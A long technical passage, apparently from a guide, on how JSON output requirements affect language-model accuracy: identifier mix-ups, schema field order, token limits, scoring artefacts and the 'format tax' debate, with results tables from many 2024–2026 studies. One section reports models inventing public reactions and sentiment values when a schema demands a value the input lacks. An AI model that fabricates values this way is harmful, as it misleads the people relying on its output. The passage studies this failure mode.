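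Identifiers matter more when one prompt holds many items, because the program needs them to match each result to its input. *PromptPack* (2026), a system for labelling advertisements, gives each item an identifier that the model must copy into its reply, so the program can match results to items even if the reply is incomplete or out of order. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), a study of school writing, sent sentences in batches of 30 and rejected a batch unless the identifiers came back complete and in the same order. Both methods can reveal a missing item, but neither reveals when the model has put the label for sentence 12 beside the identifier for sentence 13.

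Accuracy on items with known answers indirectly measures such mix-ups, since a label attached to the wrong item will often be incorrect. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded, with up to 1,000 tweets in a prompt. Six of the eight stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100, so mix-ups can't have been common in those six at those sizes.

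Nested data is harder. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) had models rearrange records of transport stops into JSON, where a correct record can end up under the wrong trip. When short labels such as `t1` and `t2` replaced the original trip identifiers, perfect outputs fell from 8 to 3 out of 24 for a Qwen model and from 24 to 17 for a Gemma model. A likely reason is that the numbering restarted on each route, so `t1` no longer identified a single trip. But the two versions ran in separate batches with different settings, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. In another condition, which dealt with the order of the records, both models got all 24 right with either kind of label.

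Often the model doesn't need to handle the identifier. A shop that requests one description at a time knows which kettle it asked about, so its program can fill in `id`.

### Required fields with nothing true to put in them

A schema can require a value that the input doesn't contain. The `in_stock` example above showed how a mask can hide a model's uncertainty. Even without a mask, a model may invent a value because the prompt lists the field as required.

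*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this on 13 models with questions that had no answer. One set of inputs was social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe the public reaction in prose, in JSON with an option such as `insufficient_evidence` or `null` in every field, or in JSON that required a concrete value. Any claim about what people had said was invented. The table shows how often each model made such a claim.

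| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The clearest case is GPT-5.5, which almost always pointed out in prose that there were no replies to read, but invented a public mood in all 40 trials when given required fields. Haiku never invented one because it refused in prose every time, and Opus also refused in 39 of 53 trials. Those refusals are honest, but a program expecting JSON would register an error.

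Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent reactions. This explanation fits GPT-5.5 much better than the open models, most of which invented a reaction in over 80% of their answers even in prose, leaving little room for a required field to raise the rate. The comparison is also a little uneven, because another model scored the prose while code scored the JSON.

The type of field matters as well. In a second test, GPT-5.5 received support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it invented a value for `customer_sentiment`, which accepted only listed values. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write "no quote available". When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly, so their refusals elsewhere were not due to a general reluctance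 to fill in forms.

Some prompts explicitly ask for invented values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells the model to fill an unreadable required string with `#`, or with the first allowed value if the field has a list. A program can recognise `#` as a placeholder. But if a kettle's `stove_type` field allows "gas", "induction" and "electric", in that order, the model should enter "gas" when the label is unreadable, which is the same value it would enter for a kettle that really is for gas.

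Yun and colleagues cite a survey by Iwanowski and Gahbler (2025), *Multiple Large AI Models’ Consensus for Object Detection*, for the finding that a required structure can also lead models to report objects that aren't in an image. Yun and colleagues' own results suggest that examples in the prompt can be another source of false values. On real photographs, one model's plant counts were off by 8.5 on average with no examples. The error rose to 19.7 with examples from simulated plots and fell to 2.7 with examples from real plots. Yun and colleagues think models often copied values from the examples instead of reading them from the image. Developers who put a sample object in a prompt can test for this by checking whether its values turn up in the output.

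### When "none" or null helps

An option such as `null` or "unknown", suggested above for `in_stock`, helps only if the model uses it. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026; not the Lee of *The Format Tax*) tested whether models do so in tool calls. The models had to choose one of ten tools, or answer "None" if no tool suited the request. Half of the 400 items had a suitable tool, and the other half used the same requests with that tool removed.

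Lee tested three versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean, and compared three conditions with the same prompt. The model could write freely for up to 256 tokens, had to stop after one line, or had to write one of the ten tool names or "None". The one-line condition separates the effect of a short answer from the effect of restricting the answer to the list.

Restricting the models to a list of answers made them more likely to name a tool, even though the list included "None". In English, the smallest model correctly declined in 65% of cases when it could write freely, but in only 35.5% when it had to choose from the list. Its accuracy on requests that did need a tool rose from 26% to 43%. Across the six combinations of model and language, the list clearly reduced correct refusals in four and clearly increased them in none, while correct tool choices increased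 in all six.

The middle condition shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered correct refusals by 20 points and adding the list raised them by 19.5, so the overall change was almost zero. Much of that recovery came from answers becoming readable. Across all the models, the list turned 698 wrong answers into a correct "None", and 545 of those had contained no readable answer before. Lee concludes that the list makes answers readable without improving the decision. These results come from small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

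Usman's results suggest that models sometimes use an option to abstain when the schema offers one. GPT-5.5 used `insufficient_evidence` or `null` whenever it was available, and Opus 4.8 usually did, but Sonnet 4.6 rarely did. With constrained decoding, five open models never used the option in any of the three fields that described the public reaction. Some of them could produce the value, because they used it for the level of controversy, but only after inventing a mood, a list of themes and a typical reply.

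Telling the model not to guess is no substitute for giving it an option not to answer. When models responded in prose, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut inventions from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, though each model had only ten trials.

A developer who adds `null` should test it on inputs with and without the value, since a model that always answers `null` would also never invent anything. Two benchmarks named *ExtractBench* score missing values differently. *ExtractBench* by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) distinguishes an explicit `null` from an omitted field, and counts missed and invented values as different errors. The other *ExtractBench* (2026), for business documents, treats an omitted field as `null`. It gives credit for a correct `null`, and an invented value lowers both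 precision (the share of reported values that are right) and recall (the share of expected values that the model got right).

For the kettle's `id`, the shop could add "not_found" to its list of product numbers. The model could then return that instead of picking the wrong kettle, and the program could send those cases to a person.

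## What a JSON requirement does to accuracy

A required field can lead a model to invent a value that the input doesn't contain. A JSON requirement may also make the model worse at working out the answer, even when the input contains everything it needs. The usual measure of this loss is the format tax, which is accuracy with free-form answers minus accuracy under a required format, in percentage points. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems in prose and 74% in JSON, the tax is six points. A negative tax means the format improved accuracy.

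Published estimates of how requiring JSON affects accuracy range from gains of several points to losses of more than 50, sometimes for the same model. Most of the spread comes from differences in the model, task difficulty, schema length, output token limit, and how researchers extract and score the answers.

### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free-form answers with JSON requested only in the prompt and with JSON mode. Their format had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and they averaged each score over several wordings of the prompt. The table shows some of their results as percentage accuracy. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In DDXPlus, the model chooses one of 49 diagnoses for a patient.

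| Model | GSM8K: free-form | JSON requested | JSON mode | DDXPlus: free-form | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | not tested | 33.8 | 52.0 | not tested |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning but can help with classification, perhaps because they leave the model fewer ways to answer.

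Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning ability. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 56.7% in prose to 1.8% in JSON mode. All of its JSON-mode responses gave the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without working through the problem first. Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points on GSM8K, where 60% of its JSON responses had parsing errors. Parsing errors don't explain all of the losses, though, because GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points on GSM8K with almost none.

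Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of .txt, the company behind Outlines. Kurt mainly objected that the free-form and JSON prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing the tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt also objected to using a second model to extract the answers. On one stored set of free-form outputs, measured accuracy was 35% when a strict text pattern extracted the answers, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

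Kurt then reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. With enforced structure, the model scored 78% on GSM8K, 77% on last letters and 44% on tracking shuffled objects, compared with 77%, 73% and 41% without it. These gains are small. The four points on the 150-question last-letter test amount to six answers, and the 73% is a score for JSON without enforcement rather than for prose. The rerun is therefore decent evidence that enforcement does no harm when the prompt describes the format properly, but weaker evidence about the effect of asking for JSON at all.

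Tam and colleagues found milder effects in a newer model, GPT-4o-mini. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% with OpenAI's schema feature and 94.6% in prose. On the last-letters task, it scored 86.1% with the schema feature and 83.1% in prose.

### Open and closed models

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, which developers can use only through a provider's service. The models answered in free-form text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language). In each format, reasoning came before the answer, and a response could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

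The table gives the JSON results on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The last two columns show the change from free-form accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 90.5 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
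| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 88.2 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 88.9 | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 91.8 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 78.3 | +2.1 | +4.7 |

Every open model lost accuracy, although Nemotron lost only about a point. The closed models mostly held steady or gained. The main exception was GPT-5 nano, an older model, which lost 11.3 points on logic puzzles when prompted for JSON. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on the same puzzles. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that GPT-5.4 nano solved only with a format and found that most of its free-form failures were real reasoning errors. They think the template helped the model work through the clues in order.

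The loss in accuracy also depended on the task. Across all four formats, with and without enforcement, the open models showed a statistically significant loss in 40 of 48 comparisons on mathematics and 26 of 48 on logic puzzles, but only 6 of 48 on graduate-level science questions. The science test has just 198 questions, too few to detect many small losses.

To find the source of the accuracy loss, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and switched constrained decoding on and off for 72 combinations of open model, task and format. They found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, accuracy was already lower when the prompt asked for the format and nothing enforced it. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from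 57.3% to 55.7%. Adding the schema or sample answers to the prompt didn't remove the loss.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a format request changes how much working the model writes. In 71% of cases the formatted response was shorter than the free-form one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. The models answered each question only once, at a temperature of 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output. Some answers would therefore have changed between two free-form runs as well, which weakens this evidence a little.

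One closed model, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly when the software enforced formats other than JSON. With XML enforced, it lost 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

The shop in the kettle example wants good prose rather than solved equations. Lee and colleagues tested writing, but only in LaTeX. Using LaTeX lowered the quality scores that another model gave to five models' writing by 5 to 16 points, and stripping out the markup before scoring made little difference. They did not test whether JSON has the same effect on product descriptions.

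### Longer schemas and harder problems

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a much longer schema, called "heavy", that takes 1,774 characters to describe. The model has to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, write numbered steps with a check on each, suggest an alternative method, consider edge cases and finally give the answer.

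A long, demanding prompt might lower accuracy in any format, so Fan wrote a 1,280-character control prompt that asks for the same material in prose. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs, on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. The short prompt only tells the model to think step by step and give a number.

| Model | Short prompt, free-form | Detailed prompt, prose | Heavy JSON |
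|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the detailed instructions lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 19. A heavy XML version scored the same 34.3% as JSON, so the drop isn't specific to JSON's syntax.

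Fan then varied the length of the schema. The light version has one reasoning field and one answer field, and the medium version has an approach, a list of steps and an answer. Fan ran these tests separately, so the baselines differ a little from those above.

| Model | Free-form | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
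| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With the light schema, no model lost more than a point of accuracy. The heavy schema lowered accuracy for three of the four models. GPT-4o fell to 17% with the answer-only schema for a different reason, which is that this schema leaves the model no place to write its working.

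Format may affect Sonnet's accuracy more than the tables suggest. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the heavy schema, it scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. But if the change lowered scores only with the heavy schema, format still affects accuracy for anyone using the service afterwards.

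Fan also compared ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini. The model scored 60% in free-form text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the heavy schema in the prompt, and 10% when Fan forced it to submit its answer through a function call. When forced, it wrote only the function's arguments, and its median output was 328 tokens, compared with 752 in free-form text. When Fan let the model decide whether to call the function, it did so for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. Developers who force a function call just to get data back, as in the earlier `save_product` example, should therefore be careful with tasks that require reasoning.

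### Why Haiku 4.5 loses 36 points in one study and none in another

Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 did slightly better at mathematics in JSON, but Fan's main experiment showed a 36-point loss. Fan's other runs account for nearly all of the difference.

| Study | Schema | Token limit | Free-form (%) | JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | 91.8 | 92.9 requested, 94.8 enforced |
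| Fan | Light | 2,048 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Fan | Heavy | 2,048 | 88.7 | 52.5 |
| Fan | Heavy | 4,096 | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| Fan | Heavy | 8,192 | 88.7 | 84.0 |

Haiku's accuracy drops sharply only when a long schema is combined with a low token limit. At 2,048 tokens, it hit the limit on 49% of its heavy JSON responses. The answer is the last field, so a response that is cut off usually doesn't include it, and Haiku got 45 of those 49 problems wrong. Sonnet hit the limit on only 5%. On the problems both models solved in free-form text, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665, so Haiku had far less room for the schema's other fields.

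This also weakens some of Fan's conclusions about Haiku. Fan says that every response yielded an answer and that the differences reflect genuine reasoning errors. But when the scoring program finds no answer field, it takes the last number in the response, which may be any intermediate value if the response stops halfway. Fan also uses the prose control to argue that the format itself lowered Haiku's score by 28 points. But with the higher limit, heavy JSON scored 84.0%, above the 80.7% for detailed prose in the main experiment.

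At 8,192 tokens, a gap of 4.7 points remains between free-form text and heavy JSON, and the JSON score is uncertain by 3.4 points either way. Fan's harder problems and longer schema could easily account for the gap.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, never reached the token limit, and raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 moved its heavy JSON score only from 34% to 36%. Fan's explanation is that tracking fields, types and brackets competes with the reasoning for a limited capacity. The experiments fit this idea but can't confirm it, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o-mini spent fewer tokens on the mathematics. It wrote 852 tokens with the heavy schema, only 100 more than in free-form text, although the schema asked for a great deal besides the solution.

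### Token limits and scoring can create a tax

*Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, describes a 27-point format effect that turned out not to exist. Qwen3-8B first scored 27.2% on GSM8K in free-form text, although it normally scores about 92%. The free-form condition had left the model's thinking mode on, so it wrote out long reasoning and reached the token limit before answering. The effect disappeared when thinking was turned off.

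In the same book, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 92.0% with a limit of 512. Near such a limit, a schema that uses a hundred tokens to restate the question could lower the score by many points without affecting the model's reasoning. Anyone comparing formats should report how many responses hit the limit in each.

Scoring can have a similar effect. The book's author applied three extraction rules to one fixed set of outputs and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. Lee and colleagues found that a format comparison goes wrong when the scoring rule suits one format better than another. Their scoring program marked "10%" as wrong when the answer key had "10". Of the answers that a model acting as judge considered correct, the program rejected 3.3% of the free-form ones and 10.5% of the Markdown ones. When they used the judge to score MATH-500 instead, the average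 accuracy loss from requiring a format fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from the scoring.

### GPT-4o and the difficulty of the task

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found that the output format had no significant effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They used eight reasoning datasets and tested JSON, XML and YAML, with the same reasoning and answer fields in the free-form and structured versions. They also varied the role that the prompt gave the model, to separate the format's effect from that of the instructions.

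The figure of 48 overstates the size of the study, because Yuan and colleagues judged each of 24 combinations of dataset and format at two significance levels, 5% and 10%. They found an effect in two combinations at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% level, where chance would produce two or three. These results are what one would expect if the format made no difference.

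These results don't prove that requiring JSON has no effect on accuracy. GPT-4o scored about 95% or more on three of the datasets, which leaves little room to measure an effect. On a set of questions about running computer systems, it scored 25% in free-form text and 33% in JSON, but the eight-point gain counted as no effect because it wasn't statistically significant.

In Fan's tests, GPT-4o lost 12 points on hard mathematics with a heavy schema, which does not contradict the results from Yuan and colleagues, who used a light one. With a similarly light schema, GPT-4o gained two points on the same problems, which is within the margin of error. On GSM8K, where all four of Fan's models scored at least 90% in free-form text, even heavy JSON changed no score by more than four points.

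Difficulty may matter for stronger models too. Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7 133 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% in JSON. The usual test for such a result, McNemar's test, ignores every problem on which the two formats agree. Opus solved 10 problems only in free-form text and 3 only in JSON. If the format made no difference, each of these 13 problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

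```
p = 2 · [C(13,0) + C(13,1) + C(13,2) + C(13,3)] / 2^13
  = 2 · (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 8192
  ≈ 0.09
```

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* problems from *n*. A probability of 9% is suggestive, but it doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. Opus also lost four points on graduate-level science questions, again without reaching that standard. Pooling the two tests gives a probability of 2.4%, though Fan decided to pool them only after seeing the results. On a much harder test, where Opus solved under 30% of the problems, JSON made no difference.

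Fan takes this as a sign that the closed models in *The Format Tax* seemed unaffected only because the tasks they were tested on were too easy. That is possible, but the evidence is only seven AIME problems and eight science questions.

Smaller models were more sensitive in Yuan and colleagues' study as well, with an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was consistently unaffected.

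### The request or the mask

Lee and colleagues blame the request for most of the tax. *Inference for Reasoning Models* has a chapter called "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Its experiment used 200 GSM8K problems, five random seeds and three open models with thinking turned off:

| Model | Free-form (%) | Cost of the request | JSON requested (%) | Cost of enforcement | JSON enforced (%) |
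|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 3.4 | 80.5 | 25.3 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | −5.7 | 79.5 | 4.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | −4.2 | 95.1 | 1.2 | 93.9 |

A negative "cost" means that accuracy rose. Requesting JSON raised accuracy for two of the three models, but enforcing it lowered accuracy for all three. The chapter's title is based mostly on Llama's result, since the other two drops are small and the book calls the gpt-oss figure noisy.

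Qwen3-8B is the only model tested in both studies. On GSM8K, requesting JSON raised its accuracy by 4.2 points and enforcing the format lowered it by 1.2. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the request lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and enforcement lowered it by another 6.5. The prompts and enforcement software also differed, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap in results, but the effect of a JSON requirement clearly varies even for the same model.

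The disagreement also shrinks when the comparison is limited to JSON and mathematics. The 1.6-point average that Lee and colleagues report for enforcement covers four formats and three tasks. For JSON on MATH-500, the six open models in the earlier table lost an average of 6.6 points from the request for JSON and a further 4.3 from enforcement, a much more even split than in the headline figures.

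The 25-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to explain, because Kurt found no loss from enforcement on the same benchmark with the closely related Llama 3 8B. The chapter doesn't list the fields in its schema. A schema without a reasoning field could cause a loss this large, but then Qwen3-8B would probably have lost accuracy too. The book sensibly recommends measuring the loss for the particular model, schema and software in use.

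*The Constraint Tax* tested models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. It compares enforced JSON with JSON requested only in the prompt, so it measures the added effect of enforcement, not the full format tax defined above. Its formula also counts any gain from enforcement as zero.

Enforcing an answer-only schema lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0% over 3,000 problems. For a program that can read only valid JSON, the loss was one percentage point, because just 12.0% of outputs were both correct and usable without enforcement. More seriously, the share of outputs that fitted the schema but were wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and no parser or validator would have caught these errors.

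Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the answer-only schema. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, as one would expect if the models could no longer write down the first step. In a smaller test on four models, accuracy was 36.5% with a schema that included a rationale field, 26.8% with the answer-only schema and 31.5% with the unenforced prompt. One model, SmolLM2, did better with enforcement even without a rationale, because its unenforced JSON was often broken.

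The most striking result in *The Constraint Tax* comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had to turn meeting requests into function arguments for calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when prompted for JSON, but only 48.0% when software enforced the same schema. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting with Leo.

This is puzzling because all 200 entries were already valid without enforcement, and a mask should not change valid output. The enforcement software may have been stricter than the validator, for instance about spacing or field order, and so blocked valid outputs, or it may have had a fault. *The Constraint Tax* doesn't isolate the cause, but it finds that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different program enforced the same schema. The calendar result is a good reason to test a particular setup, but it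 doesn't reliably show how much enforcement affects accuracy in general.

### Formatting after the answer

If writing JSON interferes with reasoning, the model can reason first and then write the JSON. Tam and colleagues tried this with two requests, one for an answer in prose and one to convert that answer to JSON. Most models scored nearly the same as with prose alone, although Llama 3 8B sometimes made mistakes in the conversion.

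Lee and colleagues tested the same idea on their open models. Compared with writing the reasoning and the format together, the two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in only 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. In some cases the reformatted answers were more accurate than the original free-form ones, by seven points for Qwen3-8B on science questions. The second request must have done more than change the format, perhaps by giving the model a chance to correct its answer. The method requires a second call and roughly twice as many tokens.

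Fan put both steps into one response. The prompt told the model to solve the problem in plain language and then, below a separator, to rewrite the solution as JSON.

| Model | Free-form (%) | JSON after the solution (%) | Heavy JSON throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 56.7 | 37.4 |

Some of the recovery with the two-part prompt may come from its shorter JSON schema, which has only three main fields, while the heavy schema has many more. In Fan's earlier test, a shorter schema was enough on its own to remove the accuracy loss. A single response with prose before the JSON also won't parse as it stands, so the program has to extract the JSON object first.

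Enforcing the format seems harmless, and may even help, if it starts after the reasoning is over. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) let six Qwen models reason freely about the last-letter task and then enforced the format only on the final answer. Accuracy was 1.1 to 2.7 points higher than with the same reasoning and an unenforced JSON answer. For most of the models, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs, but all six improved. In the small test from *The Constraint Tax*, late formatting also gave the best result, at 40.7%.

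Models with a thinking mode separate reasoning from formatting by themselves. With thinking on, the open models in *The Format Tax* averaged within three points of their free-form accuracy, or above it, across the four formats. Opus 4.7's accuracy loss on the AIME problems shrank from 5.3 points to 2.3 when Fan turned on extended thinking. However, thinking did not reduce the harm that LaTeX did to writing, and it needs a high token limit.

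### Results from the second half of 2026

Opus 4.7 is the strongest model that Fan or Lee and colleagues tested, and newer models have overtaken it. More recent papers mostly mention the effect of JSON in passing.

*Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems that produces a fairly elaborate JSON object, in which each goal, derivation and verdict begins with a free-text reasoning field. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Only 34 of 4,085 responses needed a second attempt because of bad formatting. The two methods differ in more than their format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring JSON, but it does show that a system can use a detailed schema and still have good accuracy if the schema leaves room for reasoning throughout.

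*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested an open model on 360 logic tasks. The model scored 77.2% with the original output requirements, 74.7% with explicit JSON and 71.1% when the JSON also had to contain evidence. Raising the token limit from 2,048 to 3,072 under the original requirements added 7.8 points, more than the drop with either JSON format. According to the paper, decisions followed a different trend in a larger experiment with Astra, a newer model.

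Enforcing a JSON schema can still make small open models less accurate. In preliminary tests for *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gave substantially fewer correct answers under an enforced schema, and the researchers dropped the schema from their experiments. They suspect that it kept the model from detecting and correcting mistakes as it generated its answers.

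A JSON requirement can also make answers less varied, which accuracy scores don't measure. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models for one word from a category with many equally good answers. Adding "Reply with JSON only" to the prompt, without a schema or enforcement, pushed the answers towards the most common choice. The average effect was small, and only six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually, but the model with the most unusual answers lost half of its distinctiveness. XML had a similar effect, while YAML and CSV (a plain format for tables) had none. Parikh thinks the most likely cause is training for tool use, where models learn to answer in JSON and XML.

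An accuracy test would not detect this, because every answer is valid. It could still matter to a shop that requests a thousand product descriptions in JSON and wants them to sound different, although Parikh tested single words, not descriptions.

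## Reasoning and checks written before the answer

In most of the experiments above, the reasoning field came before the answer field. Putting the answer first can lower accuracy far more than using JSON does, because the model cannot use reasoning it has not yet written.

Suppose the shop moves `content` to second place in the kettle object, just after `id`. The table shows what the model has in its context, besides the prompt, when it starts writing each value.

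| Field | With `content` last | With `content` second |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Nothing else | Nothing else |
| `reasoning` | `id` | `id` and the finished description |
| The three checks | `id` and `reasoning` | `id`, the finished description and `reasoning` |
| `content` | `id`, `reasoning` and the checks | `id` |

If `content` comes last, the checks can only be plans. If `content` comes second, the checks can report on the description, but the aim of about 50 words appears after the 33-word description is finished, too late to affect its length. A better order for this task is `reasoning`, `content` and then the checks.

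Software can also change the order of fields. An old version of Outlines sorted them alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning", so *Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) named the fields `1_reasoning` and `2_answer`. The same sorting would put `content` before `reasoning` in the kettle object.

Putting the `reasoning` field before the answer field helps little if the prompt leads the model to open its reasoning with the conclusion. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a step-by-step reasoning template stopped working well inside a long production prompt, and attributes this to instructions in that prompt to state the conclusion first.

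### How much the order matters

Writing the reasoning before the answer can make a model much more accurate when the answer takes several steps to work out. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked for the result of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B got 91.8% of the problems right when it wrote its reasoning first, and 29.4% when it wrote the answer first. The outputs were labelled sections of text, not JSON fields, but the model writes both from left to right.

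Yu and colleagues ran the same test on LLaDA, a diffusion model, which can fill in its output tokens in any order and starts with those it is most confident about. Its accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 57.3% when the answer came first in the output. LLaDA settled on the answer to a simple addition after about 10 of its 256 steps, but took about 63 steps for a formula with brackets. When Yu and colleagues forced it to write from left to right, its answer-first accuracy dropped to 47.2%. This supports the idea that committing to an answer early lowers accuracy. But Qwen scored only 29.4%, so writing order can't explain the whole difference between the models.

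The order of justification and answer matters much less when the model can answer almost at once. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.5% of factual claims correctly when it wrote the justification first and 69.7% when it wrote the verdict first. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the verdict first, at 89.5% compared with 88.0%.

On questions of opinion, asking a model to explain before it answers can change the answer without making it better or worse. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models for views on affordable housing, using the same 90 sets of prompts in each format. When the models explained before choosing, their choices matched those they gave without an explanation in 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% of cases. Adding a reasoning field to a survey or classifier will therefore probably change some of the results.

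Models that judge other models' work often give the verdict first. One JSON format in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) puts `criteria_met` before `explanation`. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to do so on such pairs, they mostly picked whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses changed the winner in 89.7% of cases when the verdict was forced, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its full output. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed most of this bias.

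A reasoning field after the answer can still help a little, because the model processes the instruction to justify its answer before it writes the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) instructed 13 models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Accuracy was higher than with a bare answer in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The models wrote the justification after the answer, so the improvement must have come from the instruction.

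The gain is small compared with the benefit of having the model reason before it answers. On GSM8K, the instruction raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 11.5% to 13.7%. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) got 80.9% from the same model on the same benchmark with an enforced JSON schema that put `steps` before `answer`. The prompts differed, but hardly by enough to explain a 67-point gap.

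### The names of the fields

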